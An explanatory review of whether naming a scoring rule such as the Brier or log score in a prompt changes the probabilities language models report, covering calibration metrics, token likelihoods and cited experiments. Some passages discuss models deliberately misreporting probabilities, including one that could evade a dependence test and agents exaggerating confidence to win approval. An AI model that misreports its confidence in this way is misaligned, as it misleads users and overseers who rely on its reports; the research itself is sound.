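# Whether stating a proper scoring rule changes the probabilities a language model reports

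## Scoring rules, calibration and the ways a model reports a probability

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question about the future with a probability. Once the outcome is known, researchers can judge the answer with a scoring rule, a formula that turns the reported probability and the outcome into a score. The most widely used scoring rules are proper, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), a review, traces the theory's development through meteorology, economics and psychology, including the first general characterisation, by McCarthy in 1956. Those fields applied the rules to people. A language model takes its instructions as text, so a user can tell it the rule in a single sentence. Experiments can test whether doing so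 changes the probability the model reports, and whether any change is an improvement.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, used two prompts that differ only in whether they state a scoring rule. In the control prompt, they asked for a probability between 0% and 100%, in a fixed format, for a question such as whether Ukraine would regain control over Crimea before the end of 2024. In the other, they added a sentence stating that the forecast's accuracy would be assessed with a Brier score, "the mean squared difference between the forecast and the actual outcome". Over 100 questions and four models, the forecasts averaged 45.3% under both prompts. The added sentence may still have changed individual forecasts, because a rise on one question and a fall on another cancel out in the average. The average forecast also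 doesn't measure accuracy.

A stated rule is a sentence in the prompt that describes how someone will score the answer. The model never receives a score. The control prompt is the same prompt without that sentence.

### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score, which dates from 1950, is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark of AI forecasting, gives as the score for an uninformed forecast. Some evaluators sum the squared differences over all the possible outcomes, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable environments for testing forecasting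 agents, uses this convention, so a uniform forecast over K outcomes scores 1 − 1/K, or 0.5 when there are two.

To see that the Brier score is proper, let p be the probability the forecaster believes and q the probability they report. They expect the event to happen with probability p, for a score of (1 − q)², and to fail with probability 1 − p, for a score of q². The expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

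The first term on the right does not contain q, so the forecaster cannot affect it. The second is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with an event whose true probability is 0.6. Alice reports 0.6 and has an expected score of 0.24; Bob reports 1 and has an expected score of 0.40. The difference of 0.16 is the second term, (1 − 0.6)². Small misreports raise the expected score very little. If Alice had reported 0.7, her expected score would have been 0.25.

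Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if only the honest report has the best expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, while the absolute difference between report and outcome is improper.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened: −log q if the event occurs and −log(1 − q) if it does not. Lower is again better. The expected score is

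−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

With natural logarithms, the slope of the expected log score with respect to q is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)). The denominator is positive for every q strictly between 0 and 1, so the expected score falls while q is below p and rises once q is above it. Its only minimum is at q = p, so the log score is also strictly proper.

The two rules thus have the same best answer but penalize departures from it differently. Suppose a forecaster reports a probability four percentage points away from their belief. This adds 0.04² = 0.0016 to the expected Brier score, whatever the belief is. Under the log score, reporting 54% on a belief of 50% adds about 0.003, while reporting 1% on a belief of 5% adds about 0.041, about 13 times as much.

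The log score's penalty has no limit, because a report of 0% for an event that happens scores infinity. Evaluators avoid this by moving extreme probabilities away from 0 and 1. *Forecast-Dojo* raises probabilities below 0.001 to 0.001, and *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) clips them to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst possible log score is about 6.9. Clipping slightly weakens the rule, which is still proper but no longer strictly proper, because every report below 0.1% gets the same score. A forecaster who believes 0.01% therefore loses nothing by reporting 0%.

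Both proofs compare the report with the forecaster's own belief and don't use the real frequency of the event. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, explains that a proper rule gives forecasters no incentive to lie about what they believe. An honest forecaster can still be badly wrong. Someone who sincerely gives 90% to events that happen 60% of the time expects the best score from reporting 90%.

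### Calibration, discrimination and Murphy's decomposition

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often events happen, so that events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) uses an example to show that a forecaster can have one without the other. In the example, rain falls on every odd day and no even day, and three forecasters each follow a fixed habit.

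| Forecaster | Forecast on rainy days | Forecast on dry days | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 100% | 0% | perfect | perfect | 0 |
| Constant | 50% | 50% | perfect | none | 0.25 |
| Cautious | 75% | 25% | poor | perfect | 0.0625 |

The constant forecaster is calibrated, because it rains on half of the days with a 50% forecast, but its forecasts are useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The cautious forecaster is the only miscalibrated one of the three, because it rains on all of the 75% days and none of the 25% days. Its Brier score is still only a quarter of the constant forecaster's.

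A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 explains why. Sort the forecasts into groups that share the same reported value. Let group k contain n_k of the N forecasts, let f_k be the value reported in it and o_k the fraction of its events that happened, and let o be the fraction over all the forecasts. Within a group the average Brier score is (f_k − o_k)² + o_k(1 − o_k). This is the algebra of the propriety proof again, with the observed frequency in the place of the belief. Averaging over the groups gives

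Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability is the average of (f_k − o_k)², weighted by n_k/N. It measures miscalibration, so lower is better, despite the name.
- Resolution is the average of (o_k − o)² with the same weights. It is large when the groups differ in how often their events happen, and so rewards discrimination.
- Uncertainty is o(1 − o), which depends on the events alone.

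In the rain example, uncertainty is 0.25 for every forecaster. The cautious forecaster has a reliability term of 0.0625 and a resolution of 0.25, while the constant forecaster has zero for both. Foster and Hart use an older two-term version, in which "refinement" is uncertainty minus resolution. The decomposition is exact when all the forecasts in a group are identical, but small extra terms appear if an evaluator pools nearby values, such as everything from 60% to 70%.

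Changing the prompt can affect either the reliability or the resolution part of the Brier score. Suppose an added sentence leads a model to move every forecast a third of the way towards 50%. The same forecasts stay grouped together and only the probability reported for each group changes, so reliability changes but resolution does not. If the sentence instead leads the model to use a base rate it would otherwise have ignored, the groups change and resolution can rise. Either effect can lower the Brier score, and the score can fall even when calibration worsens, if discrimination improves by more.

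Researchers usually report calibration separately, as the expected calibration error (ECE). They divide the probability scale into bins, most often ten of equal width, and take the absolute gap in each bin between the average forecast and the fraction of events that happened. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_k/N) |o_k − f_k|

where f_k is now the average forecast in bin k. The cautious forecaster above has an ECE of 0.25, the other two an ECE of zero.

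The ECE and Murphy's reliability term measure the same kind of error, but the reliability term squares the gaps, so the two can rank forecasters differently. Some papers treat them as one quantity. A forecaster who is 50 points off on a tenth of the questions and exactly right on the rest has an ECE of 0.05 and a reliability term of 0.025. A forecaster who is 6 points off on every question has a higher ECE, 0.06, but a much lower reliability term, 0.0036.

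The ECE also has weaknesses. Errors in opposite directions cancel out within a bin. Small samples inflate the ECE. If 100 questions are spread evenly over ten bins, each frequency rests on about ten events, and a gap of more than ten points is common near the middle of the scale even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The ECE is also easy to game, since anyone who knows the overall frequency can report it every time and get an ECE near zero. Foster and Hart point to procedures that guarantee calibrated forecasts in the long run, whatever the weather does, without any knowledge of meteorology. They conclude that a test of expertise should use the Brier score. But the Brier score alone is too coarse to show whether a prompt improved calibration. That requires the ECE together with a measure of discrimination, usually the AUC-ROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen event that happened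 received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that did not. The AUC-ROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so shrinking them all towards 50% leaves it unchanged.

The Brier score and ECE sometimes rank forecasters differently. Yang and colleagues scored language models on 1,367 events from a prediction market and used the market's prices as a baseline. The prices had a Brier score of 0.187 and an ECE of 0.069. Meta's Llama-4-Scout had a slightly better ECE of 0.060 but a clearly worse Brier score of 0.219.

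### Written numbers and token-level likelihoods

A language model's probability can mean either of two numbers. The model produces text in tokens, each a word or a fragment of one, and at every step its output layer assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The token-level likelihood of a piece of text, such as the answer "Yes", comes from these probabilities. A verbalised probability is a number the model writes out, such as "70%". The two need not agree. The likelihood of the characters "70%" is the chance that the model writes them, which may be close to 100%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, computed both kinds of number for models answering factual questions and found that the average likelihood of the answer's tokens was a poor guide to how often the answers were correct. They suggest that the answer is usually fixed during the model's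 written reasoning, so its tokens are nearly certain by the time they appear.

Either number can go into a scoring formula as q. The stated rules apply to the verbalised one, because that is the answer the prompt requests and the evaluator scores. It is harder to decide what should stand for p. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a decision maker who sincerely holds a miscalibrated belief from a model whose written probability doesn't reflect whatever governs its decisions. The proofs that a scoring rule is proper address only misreporting, and they assume that the forecaster cares about the score. Experimenters can give people a reason to care by paying them. Yamin and colleagues think that any specific assumption about a language model's preferences is hard to justify, and that a credible incentive for one is hard to create.

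### Three uses of a scoring rule

Evaluators usually apply a scoring rule after they have collected the forecasts and the outcomes are known. If the prompt does not mention the rule, the choice between Brier and log score affects the models' ranking but cannot affect their answers.

A developer can also use the rule as a training reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make better-scoring forecasts more likely, and the formula never has to appear in the prompt. Damani and colleagues added a Brier term to the usual reward for correct answers. Turtel and colleagues trained the same model separately on five proper rules. Training on the Brier score gave the best Brier score, 0.1648 against 0.1653 for training on the log score, while training on the log score gave the lower ECE, 0.043 against 0.057. The Brier gap is tiny, and each figure comes from a single training run.

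The remaining use of a scoring rule is to state it in the prompt, either as a formula or just by name. The model's parameters stay fixed, and it gets no feedback, unlike people using the calibration app that Greenberg describes, who see a score after every prediction and can adjust. Any effect has to come from how the model processes the stated rule while it writes that answer.

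## What a stated rule could change in the answer

A sentence about scoring could change the number a model writes in at least four ways. The model might pick the number with the best expected score (incentive). It might infer from the sentence what kind of number the user wants (information). It might reason for longer before answering (effort). Or the wording might resemble text by careful forecasters in its training data, making forecasts like theirs more likely (association). Several of these could happen at once, but they would have different effects, so experiments can partly separate them.

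### What each route predicts

If a stated rule acts as an incentive, its effect should depend only on its formula. A proper rule should leave an honest report unchanged and move a dishonest one towards the model's belief, while an improper rule should move an honest report away from that belief. Calling the Brier score "mean squared error" should make no difference, because the formula is the same. The belief doesn't change, because a scoring rule contains no evidence about the event.

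A stated rule could change the answer by clarifying what the number means, because a request for a probability can be ambiguous. A model might write 90% to mean that it is fairly sure of its "No", or use 100% loosely for "almost certainly". Explaining that the evaluator will compare the number with the outcome clears up the first ambiguity, and warning that confident mistakes are penalized heavily addresses the loose use of 100%. If the rule works this way, it should help most when the control prompt is vague, and a plain explanation of what the number means, with no mention of scoring, should help about as much.

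If stating a rule makes the model put in more effort, its reasoning should be longer. The extra steps may bring in a base rate or a piece of evidence that the model would otherwise have missed, so discrimination could improve as well as calibration. The choice of scoring rule should hardly matter, and "this question is very important" might work equally well. The effect should disappear if the prompt allows only a number and the model has no hidden reasoning.

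Meteorologists, statisticians and participants in forecasting tournaments write about Brier scores, so naming the score in a prompt may lead a model, by association, to write like them. If so, using the name should have more effect than describing the same squared error without it, and a passing mention of Brier scores might be enough. Calibration need not improve, because a model can imitate the style of careful forecasts, for instance by writing 63% instead of 60%, without being as accurate.

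Writing tasks provide some evidence for effort and association. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations. Each pair of texts came from prompts that differed in one element, and three other language models judged which text was better without seeing that element. Texts from prompts that stressed the importance of performing well won 76.8% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie, with a clear gain in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the model that it was "world-class" at the task, instead of "skilled", gave a win rate of 61.2%. Stressing the importance of performing well also made the incident reports about 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to favour longer texts, so some of the gain may reflect length. An essay also leaves much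 more room for visible effort than a single probability does.

### The best report under each rule

A model with a belief of 70% illustrates what the incentive route implies. "Belief" here means the probability that would best account for the model's other outputs, such as its decisions. The table gives the expected score of three possible reports, and lower scores are better throughout.

| Stated rule | Report 70% | Report 90% | Report 100% |
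|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Log score | 0.61 | 0.76 | infinite |
| Absolute loss | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Under the Brier score, a report of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, which averages 0.25 if the event has a 70% chance of happening. Under the log score, the same report scores 0.105 or 2.303, for an average of 0.76. An honest report of 70% would have a lower, and therefore better, average under both rules.

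Absolute loss is the distance between the report and the outcome. With belief p and report q, its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p)

The expected loss is a straight line in the reported probability q, so the best report is 100% for any belief above one half and 0% for any belief below it. A model that minimized its expected loss would report 100% whether its belief was 51% or 99%. At a belief of exactly one half, every report has the same expected loss.

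*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives an equivalent example with payments. A forecaster, Skylar, is paid the probability she gave to the weather that occurs. She believes the chances are 70% sun, 20% cloud and 10% rain. An honest report earns her 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.54 on average, while declaring sun certain earns her 0.70. *How to show a probabilistic model is better* (2015) calls this payment rule the naive scoring rule. With two outcomes, the payment equals one minus the absolute loss.

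Experimenters can use absolute loss to test whether a model tries to score well under a stated rule. A model that already reports its beliefs and thinks an event is 70% likely should answer 70% when the prompt states the Brier score, whether it is trying to score well or ignoring the rule. When the prompt states absolute loss, as some of Yamin and colleagues' prompts did, the model should answer 100% if it is trying to score well.

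The log score's heavier penalty for errors near 0% and 100% could also matter to a score-seeking model. Suppose it believes 99% and writes 100%. Its expected Brier score rises from 0.0099 to 0.0100, while its expected log score becomes infinite. Even if the evaluator treats 100% as 99.9%, the expected log score rises from 0.056 to 0.070. For small errors, the extra log score is roughly

(q − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

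A small error in the reported probability adds about 2 times as much to the expected log score penalty as to the expected Brier penalty when the model's belief is 50%, and about 50 times as much when it is 99%. A model that believed 99% and optimised perfectly would report 99% under either rule. A model that settled for a roughly good answer, say by rounding to the nearest 5%, would have a strong reason to avoid 0% and 100% only under the log score. Fewer extreme forecasts under a stated log score would not prove that the model was responding to the incentive, because it could also read the statement of the rule as a warning that certainty is dangerous, without calculating anything.

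All this assumes that the question fixes the event. In ordinary question answering, the model also chooses the answer whose probability it reports, so a rule that scores only the probability gives a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues address this in training by adding a point for a correct answer to the Brier score. If the answer has probability p of being correct and the model reports p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so better answers earn more. This doesn't work with the log score, because an answer with an even chance of being correct would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the zero for an answer that is certainly wrong. Stating either kind of rule would give a score-seeking model the same incentives. Penalty rules, which give credit for abstaining, can also change which answer is best.

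### Misreporting and mistaken belief

An incentive for honesty can correct a report that differs from the model's belief, but it can't correct the belief. A model that believes and reports 90% for events that happen 70% of the time has an average Brier score of 0.25, the same as the model in the table that believed 70% and reported 90%. Stating the rule gives only the model in the table a reason to change its answer, because the other model already reports what it believes.

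An honest report can be less accurate than a hedged one. If a model believes 90% but reports 70% out of habitual caution, and the events happen 70% of the time, its reports are calibrated by luck. If stating the Brier rule then made the model report honestly, both its calibration and its Brier score would get worse. Experimenters therefore can't conclude from worse calibration alone that the model didn't respond to the rule's incentive.

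*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers forecasting agents that search for news before they answer, and divides their shortfall from the best possible forecast into two parts. The information gap is between the best forecast based on all the available evidence and the best forecast based on what the agent found. The reporting gap is between the second of these forecasts and the number the agent writes. Suppose an agent's articles support 60% and it writes 90%, and the articles it missed would have moved the best forecast to 70% in half of such cases and to 50% in the other half. Measured by the Brier score, the information gap is 0.1² = 0.01 and the reporting gap is 0.3² = 0.09, which add up to the agent's average shortfall of 0.10.

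An incentive for honesty could close only part of the reporting gap, because Ye and colleagues compare the reported probability with what the evidence supports, not with what the agent believes. An agent that misreads its articles and sincerely reports 90% has the same reporting gap as one that reads them correctly but exaggerates to 90%. More effort could reduce misreading, and could also narrow the information gap if the agent searched further.

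It is hard to establish whether models misreport probabilities at all. Yamin and colleagues asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a diagnosis. If the probability had included everything relevant to the decision, the diagnosis would not have helped further in predicting the patient's true state. But their dependence test found that the diagnosis and the true state were still linked, after accounting for the probability, in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. Adding the diagnosis to a statistical predictor cut its squared error by an average of 15% for Llama-4 Scout. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the cut was about 5% to 6%, and some of the uncertainty ranges include zero.

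The written probabilities thus leave out something that affects the models' decisions, though perhaps not much in the stronger models. This doesn't necessarily mean that the models shade their reports away from their beliefs, because random variation in the number from one run to the next would also lose information. An incentive for honesty would not obviously reduce that variation. Even a perfect result on the test would not prove honesty, since Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could misreport deliberately and still pass.

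### Whether text can give a model an incentive

Even with people, a scoring rule reveals beliefs only if the experimenter assumes something about what they want. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) shows that infinitely many combinations of belief and preference could produce the same report, with the belief above the report in some and below it in others. A forecaster who wants more money may still misreport because of their attitude to risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) points out that reporting 50% can guarantee a payment of 75 under a quadratic rule. If the rule pays 100 minus 100 times the Brier score, a forecaster who believes 70% and reports it gets either 91 or 51, for an average of 79. Someone sufficiently averse to risk prefers the certain 75, and someone mildly averse moves their report part of the way towards 50%.

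The same work explains why a proper rule may not motivate effort. If the effort of research outweighs the expected improvement in their score, forecasters will skip it and honestly report an uninformed belief. For example, someone who starts at 50% and could learn enough to move to either 30% or 70% would improve their expected Brier score only from 0.25 to 0.21.

Economists designed the binarized scoring rule to work whatever a forecaster's attitude to risk. The report determines the chance of winning a fixed prize, so a forecaster who wants the prize should maximise that chance. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that people who were given information about these incentives made false reports more often, mostly towards the centre of the scale. The working-paper version, *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), reports error rates above 40% with full information, and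 only 15% of participants were consistently truthful. People told the truth most often when the experimenters withheld the numbers. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson attribute the false reports to participants misunderstanding the incentives. Explaining a proper rule can therefore make reports less truthful even when forecasters want the reward, and a language model might likewise respond to the formula as if it were advice to hedge.

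It isn't clear that a stated scoring rule offers a language model any reward it wants. The rule comes with no payment, and Yamin and colleagues' objection to assuming a model's preferences applies here. Training may also have given the model tendencies that compete with the rule. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an agent that earns a proper score and also benefits if its report leads someone to approve a decision. Suppose approval requires a report of at least 80%. An agent that believes the probability is 70% loses only 0.01 in expected Brier score by reporting 80%, so it will exaggerate whenever approval is worth more than that. If training has rewarded a model for sounding decisive, a sentence about the Brier score would have to overcome a similar tendency to exaggerate.

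Experiments that offer models a reward in the prompt have mostly found little or no effect. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and counting zeros in a grid. Promising money for correct answers had no detectable effect on performance. In *I'll pay you or I'll kill you*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that tips and threats had no meaningful overall effect on difficult academic benchmarks, although results on individual questions sometimes changed sharply. Schoenegger and colleagues' forecasting experiment also included an offer of a tip. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing the payment scheme from the prompt lowered GPT's score on an index of consistency in risky choices by only 0.004, but that larger stakes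 made Qwen's choices less consistent.

Zhou and Ackerman ranked the outcomes each model preferred by asking it to choose between pairs, such as saving lives in different countries. The rankings predicted about 94% of the choices that hadn't been used to make them. They then told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won a competition. Texts written for a highly ranked outcome beat those written for a low-ranked one in 51.2% of comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the same models to perform well had improved their texts on the same tasks, as rated by the same judges.

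These results count against the idea that models try harder for a promised reward. They are less informative about scoring rules, because a tip doesn't change which answer is best. Belotti and colleagues also capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, including reasoning, which left little room for extra effort. A scoring rule can change which probability a score-seeking model should report without requiring more work.

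Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, studied incentives that do change the best action. In one of their simulations, two agents divided a resource according to how much each claimed to value it, with a penalty of 0, 80 or 250 for misstating that value. At 250, the penalty exceeded any possible gain from lying. Five reasoning models almost stopped lying at that level, while Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without a reasoning stage, barely changed. In four other simulations, the incentive only restated a goal the agent already had, and behaviour changed much less on average. Zaman and colleagues infer that phrases such as "you are graded on accuracy" are "informational, not behavioral".

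That conclusion is too broad for their evidence. The bargaining penalty existed only within a simulation. Two of the six models also responded noticeably in an email-sorting task, one of the supposedly inert settings. The experiments better fit the narrower claim that reasoning models respond to a described incentive when it changes which action scores best. If so, a Brier rule should have little effect on a model that already reports its belief, while absolute loss should have a large effect. However, Zaman and colleagues measured manipulation, and incentives may affect forecasts differently.

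A defender of the incentive route can also reply that developers train models to follow instructions, so a model may treat "your answer will be assessed with a Brier score" as an instruction to get a good Brier score. The calculations in the table would then apply even if the model has no preference about its score. This reply fits Zhou and Ackerman's finding that an exhortation worked but preferred outcomes did not.

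A stated rule describes how the answer will be scored, so the model has to infer what it is being asked to do. Under the Brier score, an honest probability also has the best expected score, so it doesn't matter whether the model aims for honesty or for the score. Under absolute loss, a model that believes 70% would get a better expected score by reporting 100%. But a user who mentions absolute loss probably still wants a sensible probability, and Yamin and colleagues' prompt asks for the model's best estimate. The model could therefore report 70% even if it could work out that 100% has a better expected score. If it reported 100%, the incentive would explain the change more easily than information, effort or association, since none of those gives a reason to turn a belief of 70% into certainty.

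## How the written number relates to token-level likelihoods

When a model writes "70%", its output layer has also assigned likelihoods to the other numbers it could have written, which an experimenter can see if the developer exposes them. Researchers have measured a model's confidence using three kinds of token-level likelihood: the likelihood of its answer, the likelihood of "True" when they ask it whether an answer is right, and the likelihoods of the different numbers it might write. These measures can disagree on a single question, and stating a scoring rule could change one without changing the others.

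### Three likelihoods for one question

To get the likelihood of a model's answer to whether a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, the experimenter asks for "Yes" or "No" and looks at the likelihood of each word at the position where the answer begins. If "Yes" has a likelihood of 0.72 and "No" has 0.08, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words, dividing 0.72 by 0.80 gives an answer likelihood of 90%. If the answer has several tokens, the experimenter must also choose how to combine their likelihoods. Multiplying them gives long answers low likelihoods, since five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59, while their geometric mean is 0.9. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) uses the arithmetic mean.

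To measure P(True), the experimenter shows the model a proposed answer, such as "Yes", asks in a separate question whether it is correct, and reads the likelihood the model assigns to the word "True".

To get a distribution over written numbers, the experimenter has to prompt the model for a probability. *ConfTuner* (2025), which uses this distribution in training, reads the likelihood of every whole number from 0 to 100 after the word "Confidence". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reads the likelihoods of the ten digits that could follow "0.", and counts a 7 as 0.75, the middle of the interval from 0.7 to 0.8. The experimenter can then calculate the mean of the distribution. A verbalised probability is a single value from it, either a random draw or the most likely number, depending on how the experimenter runs the model.

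Even a perfectly consistent forecaster would give different values for the written probability and the likelihood of the answer's tokens. Someone who thinks a rate cut is 70% likely and must answer in one word should say "Yes" every time, so an answer likelihood of 100% is compatible with a written 70%. The likelihood also depends on wording. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, point out that when a claim can be paraphrased in many ways, each version may have a low likelihood even if the model is sure of the claim.

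Pretraining a model to predict text can make its next-token likelihoods well calibrated, but this calibration doesn't carry over to the probabilities it writes as numbers. A reader, Sune, explained why in a comment on *Are language models good at making predictions?* (dynomight, 2023). If a model continued a news story many times, the share of continuations with a rate cut might be a calibrated forecast. When the model writes a percentage instead, it is predicting which number would appear in such a text, and that number is only as good as the forecasts people wrote. Another reader added that if people round to the nearest 10%, a model that imitates them will too.

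Models may also process the two kinds of confidence separately. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies one direction in the models' internal activations that carries well-calibrated information about whether an answer is correct, and another that corresponds to the confidence they write. The two directions are nearly perpendicular (cosine below 0.04), which suggests that the models make little use of the information about accuracy when they write the number.

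*Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) separates two reasons a written number can be poor. The model may have no internal estimate of its uncertainty, or it may have one that the written number doesn't reflect. A stated rule could help as an incentive only if the model has such an estimate.

### Comparisons from 2022 and 2023

Lin and colleagues compared all three kinds of probability on arithmetic questions that GPT-3 had answered. For the written number, they fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions, each labelled with GPT-3's actual accuracy on questions of that type. For P(True), they fine-tuned it on whether each answer was right. The answer likelihood needed no training. They then tested all three on different kinds of arithmetic, using the Brier score to compare each probability with whether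 the answer was correct.

| Source of the probability | Questions with several correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Written number | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Answer likelihood | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| P(True) | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

The written number was clearly best on questions with many correct answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". This fits the point about paraphrases, because a model that knows many correct answers splits the likelihood among them. On multiplication and division questions, which have only one correct answer, the likelihoods did better, and the written number was no better than a constant. Because the written numbers came from fine-tuning, the experiment can't show how well prompting alone would work.

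In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used prompting to get written probabilities from five chat models trained with human feedback, a process that rewards answers people prefer and tends to make answer likelihoods overconfident. On trivia questions, GPT-4's written probabilities had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.024, against 0.078 for its answer likelihoods. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 0.068 and 0.140. The improvement was smaller on science questions, where GPT-3.5's figures were 0.234 and 0.256, and on questions about common misconceptions, where they were 0.389 and 0.451.

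Tian and colleagues estimated the likelihoods by sampling, because many of the models don't expose them in the output layer. They sampled ten answers to each question, grouped those that meant the same, and used the share in the largest group. Because of this grouping, likelihood being split among paraphrases can't explain why the written numbers did better. But Claude 1's written probabilities had a higher ECE than its answer likelihoods on two of the three datasets. Llama 2's written probabilities had a lower ECE on all three, but after both measures were statistically rescaled, their Brier score on the trivia questions was worse than that of the likelihoods (0.186 against 0.156).

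The form of the request also affected calibration. When Tian and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for four guesses with a probability for each, its ECE on the science questions fell from 0.234 to 0.065. This improvement was much larger than the one from replacing likelihoods with a single written number, and it came without any mention of scoring in the prompt.

A written probability can be better calibrated than an overconfident token likelihood and still be overconfident. On 5,000 questions from the prediction market Manifold, dynomight found that events GPT-4 gave an 80% chance happened about 60% to 75% of the time, and events it gave a 20% chance happened about 35% to 40% of the time.

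### Overconfidence in a model's own answers

More recent work on open models found the opposite ranking. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six chat models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. P(True) had a lower ECE than written percentages for every model. The gap was widest for Qwen3 30B (0.19 against 0.68) and narrowest for Gemma 3 4B (0.65 against 0.71).

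This doesn't refute Tian and colleagues, who asked each model about its own best guess. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, so three quarters of the answers were wrong. A model that expresses confidence in any answer attributed to it will do very badly on this test. The models' confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on how the experimenters measured it.

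Attributing an answer to the model, rather than putting the same answer in the user's message, raised the model's written confidence in it by 18 percentage points on average and P(True) by 16. The gaps were smaller for GPT-5.2, at 11 and 8 points. The effect may also occur in forecasting prompts that ask for a "Yes" or "No" before the probability, because the model then rates an answer it has already given. A prompt that asks only for a number avoids this.

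Written confidence can also be well calibrated but do little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested a version of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, mostly on reading-comprehension questions. Its written confidence had an ECE of 0.07, better than the 0.11 for its answer likelihood. But the resolution term in Murphy's decomposition, which measures this separation, was only 0.012 for the written confidence, compared with 0.051 for the likelihood. The model wrote only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers. The written confidence had a Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.134 for the likelihood and 0.16 for giving the overall accuracy every time. An evaluator who looked only at the ECE would have picked the less informative measure, though results from one small model may not apply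 to larger ones.

### Likelihoods and written numbers in forecasting

Soru and Marshall (2025), in *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events*, had GPT-4o estimate the chances of possible developments in 15 subject areas. They averaged all the numbers the model might have written, weighting each by its likelihood, instead of taking the one it wrote. The Brier score on 72 test events was 0.186, compared with 0.236 for an ordinary GPT-4o forecast. But their system also searched for trends and news, and corrected the averages with a model fitted to other forecasts whose outcomes were known, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the averaging.

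In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) used versions of Qwen3.5-27B, most of them fine-tuned on shoppers' behaviour, to predict events such as whether a customer would redeem a coupon. They varied only how they obtained the probability: they read the model's likelihood of "Yes" directly, read it after the model had written two to four sentences of reasoning, or asked for a number from 0 to 100 before any verdict. The table gives the results for one fine-tuned model on 2,000 cases, in which customers redeemed the coupon 19.9% of the time.

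| Method | Average forecast | AUC-ROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of "Yes" | 75.9% | 0.697 | 0.469 |
| Likelihood of "Yes" after reasoning | 21.3% | 0.682 | 0.219 |
| Written number before any verdict | 22.2% | 0.689 | 0.149 |

Asking for a number first reduced the Brier score from 0.469 to 0.149 and left discrimination almost unchanged. Nearly all of the improvement came from the change in the forecasts' average level. The likelihoods were 56 percentage points too high on average, which accounts for 0.56² = 0.314 of their Brier score. Subtracting 56 points from each would reduce the score to about 0.155, although some results would fall below zero. A constant forecast of 19.9%, which ignores all the information about each customer, would score 0.159, only slightly worse than the written numbers.

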